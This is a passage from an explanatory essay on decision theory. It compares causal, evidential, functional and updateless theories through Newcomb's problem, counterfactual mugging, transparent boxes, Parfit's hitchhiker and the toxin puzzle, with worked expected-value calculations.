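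P(e₁ | do(policy)) = Σ P(s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁) × P(e₂ | s, a₁, e₁, a₂)

where the sum runs over s and e₂. She is bound to observe something at the second step, so for given s and e₁ the last factor adds up to 1 over all the possible values of e₂. It drops out and takes a₂ with it. What remains is Σ P(s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁), which is also the result of intervening on a₁ alone. The later act comes too late to cause the first observation, and because the agent has set it by intervention, it is no evidence about that observation either.

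P(s) is the same for every policy. In the variant with looking, any policy of always taking one box is therefore worth $500,000, and any policy of always taking both is worth $501,000, whether or not the agent looks. An agent who evaluates policies this way takes both boxes, as she would if she evaluated acts.

### Graphs that include the decision rule

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) appear to reach the opposite result, since a causal evaluation of policies favours one-boxing in their framework. Their graphs give each ordinary variable an extra cause, called its *mechanism*, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which is the same as her policy when she has only one decision to make.

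In one causal graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule influences both the act and the prediction. Intervening on the act cuts its link to the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Intervening on the rule changes both the act and the prediction, so one-boxing comes out ahead.

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories along two axes. The first is the kind of supposition. An *evidential* theory conditions on the option, a *causal* theory intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and a *functional* theory intervenes in a graph that also treats logical consequences as effects. The second is what the agent selects and whether she conditions on her observations. She selects an act and conditions on them in an *updateful* theory, such as ordinary EDT or CDT, but selects a decision rule without conditioning on them in an *updateless* theory,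 such as FDT.

They apply the six resulting theories to Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
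| Updateful EDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateful CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, an agent who conditions on seeing the million takes both boxes under all three kinds of supposition. Under an updateless theory, she compares rules as if she had not yet looked. With a 99% accurate predictor, the rule "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, and take it otherwise" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both is worth $11,000.

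To get this result, she has to select a rule and also stop conditioning on what she sees. If she selects a rule but still conditions on seeing the million, the best rule has her take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues say it is somewhat difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which selecting a rule while still conditioning on one's observations differs from selecting an act. For causal theories, however, the original Newcomb's problem is such a case. The agent has observed nothing about the contents of the opaque box, so she has nothing to disregard, but she one-boxes if she intervenes on her rule and two-boxes if she intervenes on her act. The name "updateless CDT" is misleading here, because the difference comes entirely from whether she intervenes on her rule or her act.

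Updateless CDT is the only one of the six theories that combines one-boxing in Newcomb's problem with defection against a twin. MacDermott and colleagues describe the twins as two agents with identical source code. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause of both agents' decision rules. Intervening on one agent's rule changes what her copy of the code compiled into but not her twin's rule, so she does better to defect. The functional graph represents how the code compiles wherever anyone compiles it, so an intervention there changes both rules, and she cooperates.

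Experimenters could in principle find out what updateless CDT recommends by randomly assigning decision rules to agents. In Newcomb's problem, if they assigned the rules before the predictor examined the agents, those with the one-boxing rule would usually leave with more money. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if they assigned a rule to only one twin, the other twin's choice would not change, so the first would get less money by cooperating than by defecting.

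### Where the rule stands in the graph

Proposition 7 equates an intervention on the policy with an intervention on the act, while in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues the two have different effects. The results are compatible because "intervening on the policy" means something different in each. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, it means setting each act when its turn comes, since the graph has no variable for the policy. Every act comes after the hidden state, so nothing the agent sets can affect what is in the box. For MacDermott and colleagues, the decision rule is a variable with its own effects, including the prediction.

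Suppose we added a variable for the agent's policy to the sequential model, with an arrow from it to the hidden state. If the agent intervened on that variable, P(s) would vary with the policy, and the argument for one-boxing would work. But if she acquired her decision rule only after the prediction, updateless CDT would have her take both boxes. The verdict depends on whether the model places the chosen rule causally before the prediction, and calling a theory "causal" and "policy-based" does not settle that.

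The causal verdict also depends on which uncertainty the model places in the hidden state. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* shows that any model can be rewritten to have a single hidden state, with everything formerly hidden treated as chance in what the agent observes. Newcomb's problem then becomes a lottery in which one-boxing has a 99% chance of producing a million dollars. The rewriting doesn't change the probabilities of acts and observations or the recommendations of either evidential theory. But it changes the recommendations of sequential CDT to match those of action-evidential theory, so the agent now one-boxes. The rewriting clearly misdescribes the causes in Newcomb's problem, but the paper leaves open what general principle should decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

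### How the best policy changes with the moment of choice

Even when everyone agrees about the causes, the best policy by causal standards depends on when we suppose the agent chooses it. Cooper and colleagues make this point about a predictor who works from DNA, and adding a second predictor illustrates it more fully. Suppose the agent will face the boxes at noon today. One predictor read her DNA at birth, and the other scanned her brain at eight o'clock this morning. Each is 99% accurate.

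If she adopts a policy before the prediction and keeps to it, the policy helps cause the prediction, so one-boxing is better. If she adopts it afterwards, it cannot affect what is in the box, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

| Moment of choice | DNA read at birth | Brain scanned this morning |
|---|---|---|
| Before birth | One-box | One-box |
| Last night | Two-box | One-box |
| Noon, in front of the boxes | Two-box | Two-box |

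The two predictors are equally accurate and present her with the same payoffs at noon, but last night a different policy was best for each. The top row requires us to imagine a choice at a time when nobody was there to make one. Cooper and colleagues allow that one could in principle take this perspective and imagine intervening on one's own genes. The moment of adoption makes no such difference to an evidential ranking of policies, provided she has learned nothing about the contents of the box.

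The middle row also depends on a policy adopted last night lasting until noon. By then, taking both boxes will be better by causal standards, and under sequential CDT she cannot plan an act that she will later reject. A contract can solve this problem. In an example from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 for two-boxing, which makes one-boxing better by $1,000. If she signs before the prediction, the predictor foresees that she will one-box and fills the box, so she ends up with $700,000. Without the contract she would take both boxes, which is worth $501,000 if the box is as likely to be full as empty. Signing after the prediction would only cost her money.

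### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, argues that an agent who is already standing in front of the boxes should still evaluate policies by their causal effects. Barnett's *policy-based causal decision theory* ranks acts by the formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = a)) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and "policy = a" means that she is the kind of agent who does a in this problem. Barnett uses the same causal graph of Newcomb's problem as an ordinary causal theorist would, and differs only in intervening on the policy instead of the act.

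The agent then takes one box, because the prediction is an effect of her policy. She refuses to pay the blackmailer who writes to her about termites, because the termites are not an effect of her policy. She would refuse the vitamins for the same reason. FDT gives the same results but relies on logically impossible suppositions, whereas an agent who follows Barnett's theory imagines that her brain had implemented a different procedure, which is false but logically possible.

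To apply the theory, one has to say which physical thing the policy is. Barnett identifies it with the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is the original source code, and for a human it is some collection of neurons. Without the requirement of faithful implementation, the agent would have to treat the initial state of the universe as her policy if determinism is true, because that state would already fix everything she will do.

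Barnett's definition places the moment of choice at the origin of the policy, regardless of when the agent deliberates. If the predictor scanned her brain this morning, the neurons that implement her decision procedure already existed, so she should take one box even if she deliberates at noon. If the predictor instead read her DNA, those neurons developed after the reading. Her genes influence how she will decide but do not implement a decision procedure, so Barnett's definition implies that she should take both boxes. Yet Barnett starts from a version of Newcomb's problem that explicitly allows the prediction to rest on a gene, and recommends one-boxing in it.

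Barnett could count the genes as part of the policy. But then supposing a different policy would mean supposing different genes, and the argument for taking vitamins would apply again. Barnett sees this difficulty in a similar example, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and admits that the line between a policy and what influences it looks worryingly arbitrary.

Under the theory, whether twins should cooperate also depends on their history. In one of Barnett's examples, a professor writes an exact decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students who never make mistakes each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is both agents' policy, so each should cooperate. In another example, the professor only tells the students to design an agent with their favourite decision theory, and they independently choose the same algorithm. Neither design causes the other,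 so each agent should defect. Under FDT, the agents would cooperate in both cases because they run the same algorithm.

These examples also affect the classification above. MacDermott and colleagues identify the decision rule with the result of compiling the source code, so they conclude that updateless CDT defects against a twin. If they identified it with the shared code itself, as Barnett does, the same theory would cooperate. For human twins such as Aomame and her counterpart, no single collection of neurons implements both women's procedures. Barnett's theory would therefore apparently have them defect, even though Barnett sets out to vindicate cooperation between psychological twins.

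A causal theorist has the more basic objection that, at noon, the agent can no more change what her neurons were like this morning than she can change the prediction. Barnett replies that a policy is just a collection of pairs of problems and acts, so anyone free to choose the act is free to choose the policy. This is plausible for the policy she will follow from now on, but only her earlier policy influenced the prediction, and her present choice does not cause that earlier policy. Barnett's theory considers the causal consequences of a policy, but it relies on a non-causal link between the present choice and the earlier policy.

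Barnett holds some facts about the agent's past fixed, whatever she chooses. Suppose that a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to her, with a $100 discount if she preregistered last year. She cannot remember whether she did, and gives it a probability of *p*. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If her policy covered both acts, she would join now however unlikely it was that she had preregistered. To avoid this, Barnett distinguishes policies only by the act the agent is now deciding on and keeps *p* the same for each. The expected gain from joining is then $50 × *p* − $50 × (1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than 0.5.

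Barnett's justification is that an agent who is genuinely uncertain about a past act is in effect treating it as independent of the policy she controls. But in Newcomb's problem the agent is also uncertain about a past event, the prediction, and Barnett lets the prediction vary with her policy. The relevant difference between the cases would have to be that the agent's policy influenced the prediction but did not influence whether she preregistered. For some people that will be false, since a disposition to join the gym in January may be what led them to preregister the year before.

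## Choosing from the prior, whatever has since been observed

To rank policies, an agent needs probabilities as well as a way of supposing that she has a given policy. Updateless theories take the probabilities from her prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure. The agent lists all her possible policies and gives each policy f a score:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

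E is a complete history of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability that E would occur if she followed f. She picks the policy with the highest score, then does whatever it assigns to what she has actually observed. The scores don't depend on her observation, so she could calculate them all before observing anything.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, because a good policy usually assigns different acts to different observations. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability of red, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour that appears. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left. If the first ball is red, she says 4/9 for the second, just as she would if she had updated.

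Dai's post describes the agent as an algorithm that receives all its memories and sense data as input and must choose its output by considering everything that depends on that output. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared in August 2009 and did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, credits Dai and Vladimir Nesov as the theory's co-inventors. The theory had forerunners in academic philosophy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) mentions David Gauthier, who argued in 1994 for choosing among whole policies, and Christopher Meacham, whose 2010 cohesive decision theory has an agent act as she would earlier have bound herself to act.

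### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), published five months before Dai's post, describes the problem that most clearly separates updateless choice from its rivals. Omega, an honest being who can predict people's decisions, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. She will never meet Omega again, and paying will bring her nothing.

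She has only one choice to make, so there are two policies to compare:

Paying on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refusing on tails: $0

Paying is better by $4,950 in expectation under the prior, but worse by $100 given that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent chooses by the prior, so she pays. She would pay even if the coin had been heavily biased towards tails, as long as her prior probability of heads was greater than 1/101.

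Nesov rules out some easy explanations of why she should pay. She hears about the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract forcing her to pay. The coin was also practically certain to land tails, given the physical facts, so she is not paying to benefit a counterpart in a parallel world who saw heads.

Omega's prediction makes a difference only if the coin lands heads. An agent who is certain of tails, and who gives heads no weight, therefore has no reason to care what Omega predicted. She refuses to pay even if she counts non-causal links between her decision and the prediction, and accepts everything FDT claims about algorithmic dependence.

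The older theories can recommend paying if the agent chooses early enough. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega copies her at some moment to simulate her decision, and considers what she would commit to at different times.

| Moment of choice | CDT | EDT | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega copies her | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the copying, before she sees the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
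| After she sees tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Under CDT she commits to paying only while her commitment can still influence the copy. Under EDT she commits at any time before she sees the coin, if she takes her own choice as strong evidence of what Omega predicts. LessWrong calls both theories *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that an agent may want to commit to an act she will reject when the time comes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of the person who pays as cooperating with her past self.

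### Transparent boxes

When the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, it is not obvious what the predictor should predict. A contrary agent might take both boxes if the large one is full and only the large one if it is empty. If the predictor acted on its forecast, she would prove the forecast wrong, whatever it was. The problem therefore has to specify a hypothetical question for the predictor to answer, such as what she would do if she saw that the large box was full, or what she would do if she saw that it was empty.

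*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that the agent has four policies here, because she can take or leave the $1,000 when she sees that the large box is full, and likewise when she sees that it is empty. Suppose the predictor can tell with 99% accuracy whether she would leave the $1,000 behind in the specified situation, and fills the large box if and only if he expects that she would.

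| If full | If empty | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

When the predictor asks about a full box, the best policy is, as before, to leave the $1,000 only if the million is there. When he asks about an empty box, the best policy is to take everything if the million is there and to leave the $1,000 if the box is empty, even though the agent then goes home with nothing. An agent who updates takes the $1,000 in all these cases, and her policy is worth $11,000 in both versions.

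Updateless theory therefore does not always recommend one-boxing when the boxes are transparent. When the agent can see the million, the right act depends on which question the predictor asked earlier. If the predictor were perfectly accurate, an agent with the best policy for the second version would never see an empty box, yet she would get the million because of what she was disposed to do if she saw one. In the umbrella example, by contrast, it made no difference what a policy prescribed for an observation with a prior probability of zero.

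Some theories reach the updateless verdict in the first version without being updateless. According to LessWrong, timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, is one of them. Even after seeing the million, its agent reasons that if her algorithm output "take both", the box would have been empty. The updateful FDT of MacDermott and colleagues holds the observed contents fixed, so it recommends taking both. Counterfactual mugging is a clearer test of updatelessness, because after tails, supposing a different output doesn't change what the agent stands to receive.

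Schwarz thinks an agent who sees the boxes should take both, because that guarantees her $1,000 more than taking one, even though one-boxers usually end up richer.

### The imitation argument

Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents who choose policies outperform agents who update. They imagine a rich automated stock trader and a researcher who can predict exactly what the trader will do. The researcher has written a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the trader pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if confident that the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a trader who updates pays and loses $100 million. A trader with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher predicts the refusal and never releases the virus.

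Their general argument is brief. A policy chooser can always act as if she were updating on her observations, but an agent who updates cannot always act as if she were choosing a policy. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. An agent who updates does something after each observation she might make, so her behaviour as a whole amounts to a policy.
2. That policy is on the list from which a policy chooser selects.
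3. Two agents with the same policy do equally well.
4. A policy chooser selects the policy that does best.
5. A policy chooser therefore never does worse than an agent who updates.

An agent who chooses single acts cannot always imitate one who chooses policies, as counterfactual mugging shows. If she maximises expected utility after seeing tails, she will not pay. She therefore cannot follow the policy of paying, and the policy chooser does strictly better in expectation before the coin toss.

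The argument applies only to problems in which agents with the same policy do equally well. If someone offered a prize to people who update, whatever they then did, a policy chooser who acted exactly as they do would still not get it. On LessWrong, a problem therefore counts as fair to updateless theories when the agent's payoff depends only on what she would do given each possible input.

The argument also assumes, though Soares and Fallenstein do not say so, that an agent should be judged by her average result, weighted by the prior. By that measure the policy chooser is ahead by $4,950 in counterfactual mugging, but judged by results after tails she is behind by $100. An agent who updates wants to do as well as possible given what she now knows, and a policy that does well on average over possibilities she has ruled out doesn't help her do that. Once that assumption is stated, the argument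 amounts to little more than the claim that the policy with the highest prior expected utility has the highest prior expected utility. It can reassure someone who already accepts that standard, but it gives no reason to adopt it.

A high average under the prior also does not guarantee a high average in practice. Suppose the agent's prior gives heads a probability of 0.5, but Omega's coins actually land heads only once in 200 tosses. She expects her policy of paying to gain $4,950 a game, but over many games, people with that policy would lose an average of $49.50 a game. A better prior would have allowed for a biased coin, but the imitation argument works equally well for a bad prior.

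### Scoring a policy

The argument also leaves open how to suppose that an agent has a given policy. In a variant of the blackmail case, the researcher predicts the trader's choice from the trader's original source code, which existed before the trader could choose anything. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a trader who ranks policies only by their causal consequences still pays. They conclude that UDT must also suppose that the decision algorithm has a different output, as FDT does.

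One of their formal versions replaces that supposition with a search for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, which in the blackmail case are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Starting with the best outcome, she looks for a policy for which she can prove "if my algorithm outputs this policy, this outcome follows". She can prove that refusing leads to losing nothing, but not that paying does, because a trader who pays gets blackmailed. She therefore refuses.

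The method fails for some simple algorithms. Suppose an algorithm always outputs "low", and outputting "high", "medium" or "low" would yield 3, 2 or 1. The algorithm provably never outputs "medium". Since a false premise implies anything, one can also prove that outputting "medium" would yield 3, so the search may identify "medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein note that the problem does not arise when the procedure evaluates itself. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would then choose that policy, contradicting the proof. But the method still needs unlimited computing power, and it handles only certain outcomes, while most decisions involve probabilities.

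### Which prior?

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 0.5 in Nesov's calculation come from. The agent did not have them before she heard of the game. She got them when Omega told her about the coin, and a moment later she learned that it had landed tails. The calculation requires her to use what she was told about the coin but disregard how it landed.

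If she chooses from an earlier prior, a different policy may be best. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a rival being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose she expects to meet one of the two, with probability *p* that it is No-mega. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is less than about 0.33.

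Another commenter objects that the agent can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared. But that means updating on Omega's appearance, and if she can do that, she can also update on the coin landing tails and keep her $100. A more consistent reply is that she should have thought No-mega much less likely than Omega from the start, or that the many imaginary beings who reward opposite policies roughly cancel out. That may be right, but her decision then depends on how likely she once thought she was to meet various beings who do not exist.

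Schwarz constructs a similar rival to Newcomb's problem, "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she has worked out that the agent would take both boxes in the original problem. People disposed to two-box do better there. If the demon and the original predictor are both 99% accurate, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is the best policy only if the agent's prior makes that problem at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. Whether one-boxers do better in general therefore depends on which problems people should expect to face.

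A sufficiently early prior may not assume that the agent exists. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) describes a creator who examines an agent's design and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never having existed. Once it exists, it gains nothing by planting them, so it will plant them only if it ranks policies by a prior that leaves open whether anyone will ever run it.

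### Facts the agent could have worked out

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for the $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if the digit were even. The agent doesn't know the digit when she first considers the problem, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. She then computes the digit and finds that it is odd.

In standard probability theory, every mathematical truth has a probability of 1. Her prior would then have ruled out an even digit from the start, and paying would have been a certain loss. To treat the digit like a coin, she needs a prior that is uncertain about mathematics, and she must keep using it after doing the calculation, which is called *logical updatelessness*. In the post that introduced the theory, Dai called how to handle mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumed that the agent has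 a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities.

Demski proposes a compromise that uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs it for *n* steps before acting, but she chooses her policy at a much earlier step, f(*n*), using the rough probabilities available then. The policy determines how she will use the better probabilities she has at step *n*. One of Demski's suggestions for f(*n*) is the logarithm of *n*, so in a run of a million steps she would choose her policy within the first twenty.

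If computing the digit takes longer than f(*n*) steps, she chooses her policy while the digit is still uncertain, and eventually learns to choose paying. The same method helps when the agent can outthink the predictor. In one version of Newcomb's problem, she can compute the forecast before she acts, which would normally tempt her to take both boxes. If she chooses her policy early enough, the predictor can simulate that choice and respond to it, so she does best to one-box. In a case like the termite letter, she chooses to refuse, because no policy changes the chance of a disaster.

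Demski describes this as being mostly updateless, with f setting the degree. The earlier the agent chooses, the more mathematical facts she treats as uncertain, but the cruder the beliefs she relies on. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because it offers no guidance on how early to choose. Stuart Armstrong asks in a comment why the agent could not look for such problems at the very beginning and decide then to ignore the coin. Demski replies that the agent's beliefs would be too poor at that point to recognise the problems, and that much information cannot be neatly divided into what she should ignore and what she should use.

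Changing f does not fix every failure. The agent must occasionally pick a policy at random to learn what her policies lead to. In Demski's "troll bridge" case, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but a troll destroys the bridge whenever she crosses because of a random pick, which leaves her with 0. Demski sketches a proof that she will eventually convince herself that crossing always ends badly, and will then never cross on purpose. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this, while choosing it later makes it happen sooner. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, commenting on the post, doubted that it works.

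Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding an intermediate stage, in which the agent would use her earliest beliefs to decide how to use some better ones, then use the better ones to choose her policy. Martín Soto, who had tried similar arrangements, replied that extra stages protect her better against learning too much too soon, but also give more influence to a very ignorant early stage. Soto thinks no general solution is possible. To know which information she should not use, the agent must either have already thought the matter through, and so have that information, or have happened to start with the right prior.

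Demski now thinks it is better to let human intuitions guide which observations an agent should be updateless about. An agent who disregards too much may let her acts depend on beings that we do not believe exist, while one who disregards too little may miss chances to cooperate. This is a retreat from the original idea. If intuition decides which observations the agent may use, choosing by the prior no longer explains why she should pay Omega, because we selected the prior partly with such verdicts in mind.

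### Whole policies and single outputs

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, already used the prior, but it chose the best output for only the input the agent had received, rather than ranking whole policies. In a comment on *UDT1.01*, Dai recalls assuming that the best overall policy would somehow emerge from these separate choices.

LessWrong gives an example where it may not. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks her to name $10 or $20. She receives the sum she names only if she would also have named it after the opposite result. Suppose she sees heads, thinks it 70% likely that she would have said "$10" after tails, and treats that as independent of her present answer. Naming $10 is then worth $7 and naming $20 is worth $6, so she names $10. If she instead ranks all four policies together, naming $20 after either result comes first, with a value of $20. The revised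 theory, UDT 1.1, ranks policies this way.

The same thing happens when copies of one agent play different roles. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A coin toss decides which copy is the guard and which is the inmate, so they have different inputs. The guard gets an extra $1 whatever happens. If each copy treats the other's output as separate from her own, defecting is better by $1 in either role, so both defect.

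| Shared policy | Average payoff over the two roles |
|---|---|
| Cooperate in both roles | $2.50 |
| Cooperate in one role only | $2.00 |
| Defect in both roles | $1.50 |

An agent who ranks whole policies by the prior, as in the full version of FDT, therefore cooperates whichever role she gets. Under the FDT formula for single acts, she defects, since "guard" and "inmate" are different inputs to her algorithm. Her cooperation also depends on using the prior. Once she knows that she is the guard, she would do better under a shared policy of defecting as guard and cooperating as inmate, which would give her $4. She rejects that policy only because she still gives equal weight to being the inmate.

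### Opponents who respond

When the other player is not a copy, a policy can be valuable because of how that player responds to it. In another example from LessWrong, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, carrying out the threat would only add to her loss. Standard game theory excludes such threats because it requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach. UDT drops this requirement. Suppose that Alice loses 5 from a theft and another 10 if she takes revenge, and that Bob steals with a probability of 0.02 if she is vengeful and 0.9 if she is not. Her average loss is then 0.3 with a policy of revenge and 4.5 with a policy of letting thefts go.

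But Bob may have a policy of his own. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Slepnev, in which a person and an agent following UDT each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person completely. The person has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, reasons that it will adapt to her choice, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor does worse.

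If the person was going to write 9 in any case, the agent had no better policy. If she would have worked out the agent's policy and adapted to it, the agent could have decided to write 9 in response to a 1 and 10 in response to anything else. Her best reply would then have been to write 1, leaving the agent with $9. The player whose policy the other takes as given has the advantage, so a prior used to rank the agent's policies must include an assumption about which player that is.

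Two agents can both make the favourable assumption. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* examines a related theory in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each copy of the agent expects the other to notice her policy of going straight and swerve, so both go straight and crash. Copies who knew that they shared an algorithm could avoid this, because each would have to suppose that if she went straight, the other would too. Two agents who merely resemble each other cannot rely on that, and ranking policies by the prior does not determine which of them should give way.

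## Commitments, intentions and personal rules

An agent who ranks policies by her prior must sometimes do something that, given all she now knows, will leave her worse off. People face an everyday version of this when they make a plan, a promise or a resolution and later would rather not carry it out. Having the plan may clearly have benefited them, but it is less clear whether that gives them a reason to carry it out, especially once they already have the benefit.

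### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a motorist whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. She offers the only passing driver a reward for taking her home, where she keeps her money. She never does anything she believes will be worse for her. Once she is home, paying would be worse for her, so she knows she would not pay. She always blushes when she lies, so the driver can tell she would not pay him, and he leaves her there.

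Suppose that getting home is worth $1,000,000 to her and that the reward is $1,000. The driver takes her only if he thinks she will pay, and he judges such things correctly 90% of the time. Her two policies are then worth:

Paying once home: 0.9 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

Refusing once home: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Paying is the better policy as long as he is right slightly more than half the time. But on her doorstep she has already had the lift, so paying gains her nothing and costs her $1,000. She keeps the money under CDT, and also under EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence about whether he will drive her home. Parfit argued that she cannot solve the problem by deciding in the desert to pay, because she cannot decide to do something that she knows she will not do.

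She could escape the difficulty by *binding* herself, which means fixing the later act in advance so that she cannot reconsider it. What she should do on the doorstep may depend on whether she did this, or ever had the opportunity.

Suppose she did bind herself. From her phone, she ordered her bank to send him $1,000 that night and gave up the power to cancel. At home she has nothing left to decide, and a causal theorist will approve of the order because it brought about the rescue. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. A milder method leaves the later choice open but makes one option less attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* gives the example of an employee who keeps spending money she meant to save, and so joins a retirement scheme that penalises withdrawals.

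Suppose she could have sent the order but did not bother, and the driver misjudged her and took her home anyway. Failing to bind herself was a risky mistake. Paying him now does not undo that mistake, and its only effect on her own interests is that she loses $1,000. If she made him a promise, she may have a moral reason to pay, but that reason does not come from the value of the policy.

She may also never have had the chance to bind herself. Perhaps the driver found her unconscious, recognised her from a newspaper profile, judged that she was the sort of person who would pay and drove her home. She wakes up without having promised or planned to pay. If the value of the policy gives her a reason to pay, it must be because she *would have* wanted to bind herself, which is also the reasoning behind paying in counterfactual mugging.

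### The toxin puzzle

Many people think that the motorist owes the driver his reward, which makes it hard to tell how much the value of the policy contributes. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case without that complication. A billionaire offers the agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She does not have to drink the toxin, and the money will be in her account tomorrow morning, hours before she could.

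Most people would gladly be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But by the afternoon, drinking can no longer affect her bank balance. If avoiding the illness is worth $5,000 to her, the possible results are:

| | Drinks | Does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $995,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Did not intend to drink | −$5,000 | $0 |

Not drinking is better by $5,000 in both rows. She can see this in advance, so she expects not to drink and therefore cannot sincerely intend to. She might plan to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink and at most intends to form that intention. She also cannot bind herself, because the contract excludes side bets, hired killers, hypnosis and forgetting the terms.

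Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting, so nobody can form one merely because it would be useful to have, just as nobody can adopt a belief merely for that reason. The agent has an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that superstition might help some people form the intention. Someone who half believes that taking the money without drinking would bring bad luck may find it easy.

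The puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since the agent knows whether she has the money before she acts. But the billionaire rewards a state of mind and does not predict anything. The act matters only because she cannot get into that state while expecting not to drink. If she sincerely intended to drink and then unexpectedly changed her mind, she would keep the full $1,000,000. She might therefore get the best result in the table, but she cannot plan to get it. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find her optimal course of action, but the act it picks out is irrational, so a rational player cannot use the model.

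### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Plans also fail when preferences change along the way. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) mentions an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes there. Suppose she first chooses whether to go and, if she goes, then chooses between juice and alcohol. Once she is there, temptation changes how she values the outcomes.

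| Outcome | Value to her at home | Value to her at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | – |
| Go and order juice | 10 | 6 |
| Go and order alcohol | 0 | 8 |

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will keep to it, and chooses again at each later point. She goes to the bar for juice, changes her mind there and orders alcohol, an outcome worth 0 by the values she had at home.

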